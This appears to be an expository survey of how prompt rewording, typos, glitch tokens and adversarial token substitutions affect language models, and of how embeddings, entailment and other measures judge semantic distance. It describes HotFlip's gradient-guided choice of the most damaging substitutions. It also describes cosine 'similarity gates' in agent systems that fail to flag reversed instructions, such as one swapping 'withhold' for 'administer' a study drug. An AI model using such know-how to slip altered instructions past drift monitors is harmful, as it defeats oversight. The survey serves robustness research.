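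An experiment can also hold edit distance constant. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) replaced one, two or three words in each of 500 texts, once with synonyms and once with random words. At each step the two versions have the same number of word edits, so a word-level count can't tell them apart, and any measure that does must be using something else. This is a fairer test of a proxy for meaning than random corruption, where any measure that detects damage does well.

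### How much answers vary across rewordings

The usual edit budgets exclude most rewordings, so several studies have given models many versions of the same request without counting edits.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, wrote twelve prompt templates for each of four benchmarks and tested eight open models. For each question they took every pair of templates and averaged the difference in score:

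S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / C(n, 2)

Y(p) is 1 if the model answers correctly with template *p* and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all pairs of templates, and C(n, 2) is the number of pairs, which is 66 for twelve templates. If a model is right with nine templates and wrong with three, then 9 × 3 = 27 pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one, so S is 27/66, or 0.41. The largest possible value is 0.55, for a six–six split. The PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions.

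Zhuo and colleagues call a model highly robust when this average is below 0.1, which still allows some inconsistency. A model would score 0.1 if one template in twelve changed the outcome on 60% of the questions and no template changed it on the others.

This measure improves on comparing average accuracy because changes can't cancel out. Two templates could both give 70% accuracy on 100 questions and still disagree about 60 of them, if the model failed on a different 30 each time. Larger models were often less sensitive, and Llama3-70B-Instruct was the least sensitive of the eight, but three Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity, with the first example reducing it most. Models were also less sensitive on questions where they gave the correct answer a high probability, which suggests that rewording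 mostly changes answers the model was already unsure of.

Some of the templates go beyond rewording by assigning the model a role, offering it encouragement or specifying an output format. Specifying a format changes the request itself.

Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, measured how much the whole answer changes rather than whether it is correct. Their method, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift, gives a model up to 15 rewordings of a task, embeds each answer, and measures drift as the cosine distance between answers. Across ten tasks, the mean drift was 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.45 for Llama 2 7B, 0.58 for Phi-2 and 0.65 for GPT-Neo. The better-tuned models were clearly steadier, but all four are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

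Wording accounts for only part of the drift. Half of the tests used a temperature of 1.3, at which a model gives noticeably different answers even to the same prompt. Some rewordings also change the request slightly. The paper's opening illustration pairs a request for "a brief explanation" of an MRI result for a junior physician with "Can you walk me through this scan as if I were a medical trainee?" The second version is 13 word edits from the first, out of a possible 15, but it drops "brief", so a longer answer would be correct.

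The largest of these studies is *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had one model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, a second model answer all 132,000 prompts, and a third score the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a high average score had less spread between their variants' scores, and a straight line through the data explained 70% of the variance. They call this a scaling law. At least part of it must come from the 1-to-100 scale, because scores that average 95 can't go far above that average, and a few bad answers would pull the average well below 95.

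They also compared five rewriting strategies. One added typing errors and irregular spacing, which a reader can easily understand despite the mistakes. It produced a high edit distance and the largest average embedding distance from the original, about 0.36. Another inserted extra conditions and hedges such as "roughly", which loosen the request, and it had the smallest embedding distance, about 0.07. For these two strategies, the embedding distance was far larger for the harmless change than for the one that altered the instruction.

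## Edits that leave the meaning alone but move the model: typos, rare words and under-trained tokens

A language model doesn't correct typos before processing a prompt, so a misspelled instruction enters as a different sequence of token IDs, and any correction has to happen during processing. Edit distance counts the tokens that changed, but the effect on the output also depends on which tokens they are and where they appear in the prompt.

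### One substituted token on its way to the output

Suppose somebody changes "delete the old files" to "delete the stale files", and each word is one token. The model looks up every token in a table of embeddings, which here are lists of numbers for single tokens that it learned in training. Three of the four embeddings stay the same, and the third changes by

δ = e(stale) − e(old)

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so δ is probably small here. It would be larger if the replacement were a random piece of computer code.

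The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. In the attention part of a layer in this kind of model, each position takes in a weighted mix of information from itself and earlier positions. If the third position has a weight of 0.3 in the mix for "files", then 0.3 times δ, transformed by a learned matrix, reaches "files" in the first layer. With a weight of 0.01, almost none of it does. The edit also changes the weights, which complicates the calculation. Later layers repeat the mixing, so the difference reaches the end of the prompt by many routes. The vectors for "delete" and "the" don't change because they come before the edit.

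The model converts the last position's final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Suppose only two outcomes are possible, running the command and asking for confirmation, and running it leads by 2.0 points. Its probability is then 0.88. An edit of distance 1 that cuts the lead by 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.82, and the model still runs the command. If the lead were only 0.2, an edit of the same distance that cut it by the same amount would lower the probability from 0.55 to 0.43, making asking for confirmation more likely. This fits the result in *ProSA* that rewording mostly changes answers the model was already unsure of.

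In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carry such differences forward. They replaced 30% of the tokens in a text at random, then reset one attention head at a time (the smallest GPT-2 has 144) to its output on the clean text. Resetting a head tended to repair more of the model's predictions if it was a copying head, meaning one that raises the probability of whatever token it attends to (rank correlation 0.74). This makes sense because a copying head would pass a wrong token on to later positions, but Chan and colleagues caution that these heads may have more influence in general.

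### Same positions, different tokens

One can measure what the edit count leaves out by fixing the count and varying the tokens. Chan and colleagues did this with 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They picked 5% or 30% of the positions in each passage at random and replaced the tokens there, once with random tokens from the vocabulary and once with tokens chosen by HotFlip, a method that looks for the most damaging replacements.

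HotFlip computes how fast the model's error would rise if the embedding at a position moved slightly in each direction. This gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each vocabulary entry would raise the error. Chan and colleagues tried the 50 entries with the highest estimates and kept the one that raised the error most. Where none of the 50 raised the error, both versions kept the original token, so the two versions differ from the original at the same positions and their edit distances are equal apart from rare coincidences.

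The table shows the average negative log-likelihood, which is −ln *p* averaged over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Higher values mean worse predictions.

| Model | 5%, random | 5%, chosen | 30%, random | 30%, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
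| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

The smallest GPT-2 scores 3.92 on the clean text. At 5%, random tokens raise this score by 0.89 and chosen tokens raise it by 1.46, about 1.6 times as much for the same edit distance. The ratio is similar at 30%. Chosen tokens raise the score more than random ones in all six models.

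These figures understate how much the effects of edits can differ at the same edit distance. HotFlip tried 50 candidates per position from a vocabulary of at least 50,000, handled one position at a time, and could not choose which positions to edit. An attacker who could also choose the positions would do more harm with the same number of edits.

One weakness of the score is that it appears to cover the altered text itself, so an odd token worsens it twice, once because the token is unpredictable and again because it disturbs the predictions that follow. This would explain why raising the rate of character noise from 30% to 50% improved GPT-2's score from 7.21 to 6.73, since text that is noisy throughout is in some ways easier to predict than text that is noisy in places.

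A second measure is the normalized edit distance between the continuations that the model writes after the clean and the altered text. At the 5% rate, this distance was 0.18 with random tokens and 0.24 to 0.26 with chosen ones. At 30%, it was 0.57 to 0.58 with random tokens and 0.61 to 0.64 with chosen ones. Because the measure compares wording, a continuation that makes the same point in other words counts as different.

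Neither version of the passages keeps the original meaning, since a Wikipedia article with a third of its tokens replaced at random is close to gibberish. The experiment therefore shows only how the model responds. Anyone who estimates a model's sensitivity from random edits will underestimate the effect the same number of chosen edits can have.

Chan and colleagues also tried replacing words with synonyms, which comes closer to preserving meaning. At a nominal rate of 30% of words, random words raised GPT-2's score by 3.46 and synonyms raised it by 1.51. Part of this difference may be because the program replaced fewer words with synonyms. It took them from WordNet, a dictionary database with no entries for words like "the" or "of".

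### A bound built on the gradient

The gradient alone was a poor guide. When Chan and colleagues gave HotFlip a shortlist of one, so that it used only its top estimate, GPT-2's score at the 30% rate was 8.91, hardly above the 8.52 for random tokens. With a shortlist of 100, it was 11.65. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding, but replacing a token moves the embedding much further.

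Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, rely on the same kind of approximation to explain why prompts with the same meaning get different answers. They take a prompt's hidden state, the vector that represents it at some layer, and ask how the log probability of the correct answer changes when the wording changes. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states of the two prompts and *g* the gradient of the log probability at *h*₀. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

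log p₁ − log p₀ = g · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Leaving out the remainder, Liu and Chu get

|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 2 apart, the log probability can change by at most about 0.2, which is a factor of 1.22 in the probability. This limit depends on how far the edits move the hidden state and how steep the output is at that point, not on the number of edits.

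The inequality is approximate because the remainder is small only when the two hidden states are close. It is also usually very loose. The two sides are equal when the hidden state moves exactly along the gradient, but in 3,000 dimensions a step in a random direction typically changes the output by about 1/55 as much as a step of the same size along the gradient. Random and chosen substitutions could differ for a similar reason, since HotFlip selects replacements that move the embedding along the gradient.

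Liu and Chu tested eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using the twelve prompt templates from *ProSA*. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the gradient and the distance still increased. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier they trained, which grouped pictures of the same class in its middle layers.

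That contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, they scaled all vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, so some of the growth could come from vectors getting longer in later layers, even if the angle between them stayed the same. A high upper bound also leaves open whether the output changes. Better evidence is that forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer consistently reduced the models' sensitivity to wording. The bound was also correlated with *ProSA*'s sensitivity score within each family of models, although each family had only two or three members.

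The position of an edit also mattered, but its effect varied between models. Liu and Chu replaced one token in either the first or second half of a template with a synonym. Later edits moved the hidden state further in Pythia 1B, the two were about equal in Llama 3.2 3B, and earlier edits moved it further in Qwen1.5 4B. Earlier edits had relatively more effect in larger models within the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, but not within the older GPT-2 and Pythia families, so this isn't a general rule. Reordering the tokens moved the hidden state more than replacing them with synonyms did.

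Liu and Chu also compared typing errors with paraphrases, altering one, two or three words of a prompt. Typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. The misspelled and paraphrased prompts are about equally far from the original in words, but the misspelled ones are usually further away in tokens because a typo tends to break a word into several pieces. Liu and Chu attribute the result to this splitting. The typo is therefore the larger edit by both token edit distance and hidden-state movement, even though it normally leaves the intended meaning intact and a synonym may change it.

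This comparison is limited evidence because it measured hidden states, and a larger shift in a hidden state only loosens the bound on the output. The paraphrases were also mild, since each replaced at most three words. A full rewording that takes seven edits out of seven might well move the model more than a typo does.

### User errors in translation prompts

Displaced hidden states matter to users only if the answers get worse. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on translation from Czech to Ukrainian, English to German and English to Chinese. They took four prompts used by competitors in a translation contest and added the kinds of errors that language learners and hurried users make. They changed only the instruction, so the text to translate and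 the names of the languages stayed correct.

For each kind of error, they measured how strongly translation quality correlated with the similarity between the altered prompt and the original. The table gives these correlations, calculated across all four prompts and averaged over models and languages.

| Kind of error | Correlation with translation quality |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.77 |
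| Spelling by sound ("Tranzlate thees") | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with spelling errors | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings and typos | 0.49 |
| Learners' phrasing with spelling errors | 0.44 |
| Casual wording ("version of this pls") | 0.44 |
| Learners' phrasing ("Make this text in …") | 0.18 |

Spelling errors lowered quality more than clumsy phrasing did, which matches the order Liu and Chu found in hidden states. For one of the four prompts, the correlation for learners' phrasing was −0.67, so quality tended to be higher for versions further from the original. However, a correlation only shows how steadily quality falls as the errors get worse, not by how much.

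The choice among the four prompts mattered more than nearly all of the realistic errors. A good prompt with a few typos often beat a worse prompt without any, and the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. Similarly, Liu and Chu found that the choice of template explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the choice of question did in nine of their eleven models. One of the translation prompts makes a slightly different request, asking for a very literal translation and forbidding explanations, so not all of the difference between the prompts comes from wording.

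Schmidtová and colleagues read the worst outputs and found that the translations themselves had often changed little. Errors in the prompt mostly made models worse at following the instruction. A model would repeat the source sentence, announce the translation, or answer in the wrong language. Automatic scoring penalizes such added text. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, as its lower scores more often reflected poorer translations.

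One stress test replaced 70% or more of the characters in the instruction at random. No human could read the result, and some models asked for clarification, but they still often produced a valid translation. The two language names and the source sentence were still intact, and they were enough to suggest the task.

The study's main limitation is that programs and a language model produced the errors, with some editing by hand, because real examples are hard to collect. Errors may also matter less in translation than in most tasks, since a sentence in one language next to the name of another leaves little doubt about what the user wants. A typo in a dosage or a file name would be harder to recover from.

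### Rare words and tokens the model never learned

Correctly spelled text can also contain rare words or under-trained tokens, two kinds of unfamiliar input that are easy to confuse. The tokenizer usually splits a rare word such as "sesquipedalian" into pieces that the model has seen very often in other words. Other rare words have their own vocabulary entry and occurred often enough in training for the model to learn them. Replacing a common word with either kind of rare word, as the jargon edits in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* did, may shift the meaning a little, but the model has learned the word or its pieces.

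An under-trained token, also called a glitch token, is a vocabulary entry that the model saw rarely or never in training. Training has hardly adjusted its embedding, so the embedding carries almost no information about the string the token stands for. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that a model given such a token may invent content, produce garbled text, repeat itself, or fail to copy the string it has just read.

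Byte-pair encoding picks vocabulary entries by frequency, but developers build the tokenizer first, often from a smaller and different collection of text than the model's training data. A string that is common in the first collection can be almost absent from the second, which leaves the vocabulary with entries that hardly occur in training. For the code model StarCoder2, whose tokenizer data is public, Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained entries to single documents, one of which was a list of solutions to a word game.

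Merging leaves behind another kind of under-trained token. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy text, every "ne" is merged into "new", so "ne" stays in the vocabulary although the tokenizer never produces it for that text. Real vocabularies contain many such fragments, which appear only in unusual strings.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from tokenizers that developers reused for other models. The table shows how many tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in each model.

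| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same text, and only ten of the tokenizer's entries were under-trained. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 178 entries were under-trained. Evidently, the same entry can be under-trained in one model but not in another, depending on the training data.

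### Finding them

Land and Bartolo look for under-trained tokens in the embedding table. Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step, a practice called weight decay. Training keeps moving the embedding of a common token back to a useful value, but the embedding of a token that never occurs only shrinks. An unusually short embedding therefore suggests that its token is under-trained.

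This works when a model has separate tables for reading and for predicting tokens. If a model uses one table for both, every entry gets updated at every step, because training lowers the score of each token that wasn't the right prediction. The entries for tokens that are never the right prediction drift in much the same direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of a few tokens known to be unused and look for others with a small cosine distance from that average.

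Both methods rank tokens without giving a natural cut-off, so the researchers tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that make a model very likely to repeat a given token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. As a check, they tested 49,575 tokens, nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, and found 191 that were under-trained, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2%.

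OLMo's training data is public, so they could compare the embeddings with how often each token occurred in it. The two were strongly related from the rarest tokens to the most common. So there is no sharp line between rare tokens that the model has learned and those it hasn't, but in most models they examined, the suspect tokens form a visible, separate cluster near zero.

Output uncertainty provides a second way to find these tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask a model to repeat a token and compute the entropy of its prediction:

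H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over all vocabulary entries *v*. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6. Repeating a string has only one right answer, so high entropy suggests that the model hasn't recognized the string. In all ten models tested, average entropy was higher for tokens that failed the repetition test than for those that passed.

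Computing the entropy for every token in the vocabulary would mean running the model on each one. Wu and colleagues instead start from one token, use the gradient to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space, test the eight with the highest estimates, and continue from the one with the highest entropy. They stay close to the starting token because the gradient's estimates get worse with distance, which was also a problem for HotFlip with a shortlist of one.

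On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that *GlitchMiner* proposed actually failed, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's ranking by embeddings. *GlitchMiner* did much better on Llama 2 and one of the Mistral models, but the ranking by embeddings did better on Llama 3.1. Entropy alone would miss a token that the model confidently mistakes for another, which is one reason to confirm every candidate by asking the model to repeat it.

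### How common they are

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The extremes were further apart. Jamba v0.1, a model from the company AI21, had about 0.01%, or 6 entries, while Qwen1.5 32B had 1.6%, or 2,450 entries. Later papers give much higher figures, mainly because they use broader definitions. The results for Mistral 7B show how much the definition matters:

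| Study | What counts as a failure | Entries | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability of repeating the token below 1% | 53 | 0.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Fails to repeat it in three different prompts | 302 | 0.9% |
| *GlitchPatch* | Doesn't repeat it exactly | 3,058 | 9.6% |
| *GlitchPatch* | Fails at repeating, spelling or counting letters | 6,240 | 19.5% |

The first two studies tested only the most suspicious entries of version 0.3, so their counts are minimums. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every entry of version 0.2. Their definition of a faulty token is too broad for estimating how many tokens are under-trained, because a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. Their repetition test also requires an exact match, so a model that drops a leading space probably fails it. Across their ten models, between 12%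 and 20% of the vocabulary counted as faulty under the broadest definition.

### Giving the model the same string in other tokens

Tang and colleagues used their test to repair tokens, and the repair also helps locate the fault. The text of a faulty token can nearly always be spelled with other tokens. If a model fails on the single token but handles the same string correctly when it is split into two or three tokens, the string's meaning can't have caused the failure.

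For each faulty token, the method lists ways to build the same string from tokens that passed all the tests. It ranks them with a quick estimate, tries the best eight in full prompts, and stores the winner in a replacement table only if it also passes a separate set of checks. When a prompt later contains a faulty token, the program swaps in the stored pieces and changes nothing else. A replacement may add up to eight tokens, so the repaired sequence can be nine token edits away from the original even though both spell the same text.

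This repaired an average of 85.1% of the faulty tokens across the ten models, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. Tokens that had worked before kept working, because the table doesn't change them. The choice of pieces mattered a great deal. Undoing the tokenizer's last merge repaired only 38 to 44% in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it, and splitting into single characters or bytes repaired even fewer under the same limit on added tokens.

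Some of the 85.1% may have little to do with under-training. Spelling a word or counting its letters is presumably easier when the word is split into small pieces, even if the token for the whole word is well trained. But when Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that had failed the repetition test, the figure was still 82.2%. The experiment doesn't settle the cause for the tokens that stayed faulty. On Qwen3.8 27B, 1,473 of the 3,681 unrepaired tokens had no alternative spelling to try.

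Another repair method in the comparison, GlitchEdit, keeps the token and changes its embedding, mixing in the embeddings of normal neighbours. It repaired 58.4%, which also points to the embedding as the source of many failures. (Tang and colleagues ran this test of a competing method themselves.)

The repair also helped with ordinary tasks. When the input contained a faulty token, it raised average accuracy across five models from 45.2% to 67.8% on answering questions about named things, copying sentences and completing code. In one example, a model asked about a software library described a game instead, and inserting a single space into the library's name corrected the answer.

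Tang and colleagues also measured how much a faulty token disturbs the text after it. Repairing the token lowered the negative log-likelihood of the next 32 tokens, which were identical in both versions, by 3.8% on average. This measure avoids the double counting in Chan and colleagues' score because it doesn't score the faulty token itself.

Such failures still occur in newer systems, as Tang and colleagues cite user reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. But these tokens rarely decide the answer to an ordinary question. Only 1.9% of the items in four standard benchmarks contained a faulty token, even under the broad definition. The repair applied to 489 items across the ten models, and it corrected five answers and made two correct ones wrong.

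## Other ways to measure semantic distance

Tang and colleagues could repair faulty tokens without considering what a text meant, because the old and new tokens spelled the same string. When the words change, measuring semantic distance requires comparing their meanings. The table lists six measures that go beyond counting edits.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
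| Weighted edit distance | Two token sequences and a price list | A total price | Almost no computing, but somebody has to set the prices |
| Embedding cosine | Two texts, one at a time | A number from −1 to 1 | One run of a small model per text |
| Two-way entailment | Both texts together, in each order | Probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction | Two runs of a small model per pair |
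| Model judge | Both texts and a question about them | A verdict or a grade | One or more runs of a larger model per pair |
| Human rating | Both texts and a question about them | A verdict or a grade from each person | Several people's time for every pair |
| Output divergence | Each prompt, given to the model under study | A distance between two probability distributions | One run per prompt for the next token, many runs for whole answers |

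### Putting a price on each edit

Weighted edit distance uses the same table as the plain count, but the cost of each step depends on the tokens involved:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + del(aᵢ),  D(i, j−1) + ins(bⱼ),  D(i−1, j−1) + sub(aᵢ, bⱼ) }

Suppose that any edit involving "not" has a weight of 10, replacing a word with a listed synonym has a weight of 0.2, and every other edit has a weight of 1. "Do not delete the old files" is then 11 away from "delete the old files". "Remove files that are out of date" is 6.2 away, because "remove" is a synonym of "delete" and the other six edits add 1 each. Unlike the plain edit counts of 2 and 7, these distances correctly place the paraphrase closer than the negation.

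A word's weight doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, though. "Do not hesitate to delete the old files" gets a distance of 13, more than the prohibition, although it still asks for the files to be deleted. The list would also need high weights for "never", "keep", "unless" and many other words. Taking the weights from a general measure of word similarity could make things worse, since "ascending" and "descending" appear in similar contexts and swapping them would probably get a low weight. Weights work best when the likely edits are known in advance, as with typos that hit a neighbouring key.

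### Embedding cosine as a test of meaning

A program can use embedding cosine to decide whether two texts are equivalent by checking whether their score meets a threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists edits that such a test should reject when the two texts must express the same proposition. They include attaching a modifier to a different word, swapping who did what to whom, and changing what a negation applies to.

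Embedding models often fail on negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth gave both the same score. For example, bge-base-en-v1.5 gave the negation 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88.

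Cao then negated the first sentence of every pair in the STS-B training set. When people had rated the original pair's similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in about 52% of cases. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, this happened in about 23% of cases.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) compared negation with other changes to a sentence. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters one part of the graph, and turns the result back into a sentence. They then checked how often 29 embedding models placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as they placed a true paraphrase.

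| Change | Altered sentence at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Broader term ("snake" becomes "animal") | 8.7% |

The scores depended as much on the paraphrases as on the changes. Li and colleagues used two collections of paraphrases, with average word similarities to the originals of 0.9 and 0.4. The best model's overall score fell from 0.95 on the first collection to 0.80 on the second. Another model, LaBSE, had the highest score on the first, 0.97, but only 0.54 on the second. It presumably relied on shared wording, which helps when paraphrases share most of their words with the original.

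### Varying meaning and wording separately

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined this problem in "similarity gates", which are checks that software makes using cosine similarity. Some AI agent systems use them to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Other programs use a cosine threshold to discard duplicate documents, reuse a stored answer or grade a new one.

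In the study's texts, a naturally worded reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while a faithful restatement in fresh words had an overlap of about 0.06. These figures are Jaccard overlap, which counts each different word once. The file prompts are typical. "Delete the old files" has an overlap of 0.67 with "do not delete the old files" and 0.10 with "remove files that are out of date". A cosine similarity that mostly follows wording would therefore rank the prohibition as the closer match.

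Frias measured how well cosine separates the two kinds of rewrite using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, counting ties as half. A perfect measure gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a measure that always scores reversals higher gets 0.

Frias tested nine configurations of embedding models on two tasks, judging whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a rewrite keeps a constraint. Comparing close reversals with distant restatements gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and at most 0.04 in the rest, which means the models almost always scored the reversals as closer to the originals than the restatements were. Because the reversals also shared far more words with the originals, the comparison can't show whether the models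 failed to detect the reversal or responded strongly to wording.

The study's two-by-two design separates these explanations by writing four versions of each original. This is what it looks like for "delete the old files":

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | please go delete the old files | remove files that are out of date |
| Opposite request | do not delete the old files | keep files that are out of date |

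Both prompts in the left column have an overlap of 0.67 with the original, and both in the right column have 0.10. Comparing prompts within a column shows the effect of meaning, while comparing them within a row shows the effect of wording. Comparing "do not delete the old files" with "remove files that are out of date" is misleading because both meaning and wording change.

With overlap held fixed, the AUROC for meaning rose to between 0.44 and 0.82, depending on the configuration and the task. For close wording alone, the two strongest configurations, bge and mxbai, reached 0.90 on the first task and 0.79 and 0.82 on the second. These models could therefore distinguish many reversals from paraphrases once the reversals no longer had more shared words. All nine configurations still responded very strongly to wording, separating close from distant versions with an AUROC of at least 0.975.

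A single cosine threshold still separates faithful rewrites from reversals poorly. The best threshold for close wording differed from the best one for distant wording by a median of 0.26. Frias tested five thresholds that existing software uses or vendors recommend. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful rewrites accepted and reversals rejected, had a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for accepting everything, and never exceeded 0.70.

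### The check that approved everything

Frias also audited a check already in use that was meant to raise an alarm when an agent's instruction drifted from its original meaning. It raised no alarm for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One, which scored 0.96, replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness.

The threshold explains part of this result. The check flagged an instruction only if its cosine similarity fell below 0.60, and no altered instruction scored below 0.83, so it caught none of them. It also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so its fault was approving everything rather than preferring reversals. A better threshold wouldn't have helped much, because balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58 even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data.

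In the first of two sets of rewrites, this check did worst on instructions weakened from "must" to "should", which all scored higher than every faithful rewrite, for an AUROC of 0. The AUROC was 0.16 for changes of quantity or unit and 0.43 for negations. The order was similar in the second set, written in a separate session, except that the check did worst on quantities.

Replacing the check's embedding model with mxbai, one of the two strong configurations, didn't fix the check, which had an AUROC of 0.49 on the first set and 0.43 on the second. In both sets, the rewrites that broke the meaning tended to stay closer to the original wording than the faithful ones did, so mxbai's ability to detect reversed meanings when overlap with the original was equal helped little.

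The study is small, with one author, ten pairs per cell for each task, and labels from a single annotator. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons at close wording were clearly better than chance. One language model generated the texts, mostly short instructions about software or medicine, and Frias audited only one working system from end to end. The exact figures could change considerably with other texts, but the argument against the diagonal comparison doesn't depend on them, because that comparison changes wording and meaning together at any sample size.

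### Is negation missing from embeddings?

Other studies suggest that embeddings contain information about negation that cosine underuses. In models that embed both text and images, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that putting "not" in front of a concept moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, in a similar direction for different concepts. An ordinary similarity score could still rank the wrong image first. Cao's proposed remedy uses this information by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, without changing the embedding model.

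*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias et al., 2026) adapted the *Sentence Smith* method to more than 275 languages. A model has to place a non-English sentence closer to its English translation than to an altered version of that translation. Negation was the easiest of the four changes tested, but it was the second hardest of five in *Sentence Smith*. One likely reason is that neither English sentence shares many words with the non-English one, so wording gives the altered version little advantage. The two studies also tested different models, which may explain some of the difference.

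In one of the *ALEE* datasets, accuracy fell by about 16% when the texts were paragraphs instead of single sentences, although only one sentence in each altered paragraph had changed. Dividing edit distance by length has the same weakness, because the same edit counts for less in a longer text.

Embeddings also miss changes other than negation. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that recent embedding models were nearly perfect when the altered text named a different person or thing. They did much worse when the only change was to an attribute, such as a colour, or to the relation between two objects. The study also tested BERTScore, which compares texts through their word embeddings, on news summaries. In 64% of cases, BERTScore rated a decoy full of matching words at least as high as the real summary.

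### Checking entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes both texts as input and estimates the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neither. Two texts are equivalent under this test if each entails the other. Checking one direction isn't enough, because "a penguin escaped" entails "a bird escaped" but not the reverse.

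Instructions are neither true nor false, so to test for entailment, they must first be turned into statements such as "the user wants the old files deleted". The prohibition then contradicts the original in both directions. The rewording about files that are out of date is harder to classify, because a strict reader would say that neither statement entails the other, since old files can still be current, while a lenient reader would say that each entails the other. Under the strict reading, neither edited prompt is equivalent to the original, but the separate label for contradiction still distinguishes the prohibition from the rewording.

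Two-way entailment takes much more computation than cosine for large collections, because the model has to read every pair in both directions. Comparing 10,000 texts with each other takes nearly 100 million model runs, whereas cosine needs only 10,000 runs and some simple arithmetic.

Li and colleagues used an entailment model to filter their altered sentences, keeping only those it labeled contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of the remaining sentences and found that 98% to 100% differed in meaning from the original. This is good evidence that the filtered sentences differ in meaning, but weaker evidence that the model can detect such differences, since the program was designed to change every sentence. The check also doesn't show how many genuine changes the filter discarded. Michail and colleagues used a looser filter that rejected a pair if the entailment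 probability exceeded 0.8 in either direction. They acknowledge that this conflicts with changes like "penguin" to "bird", which alter the meaning but create one-way entailment.

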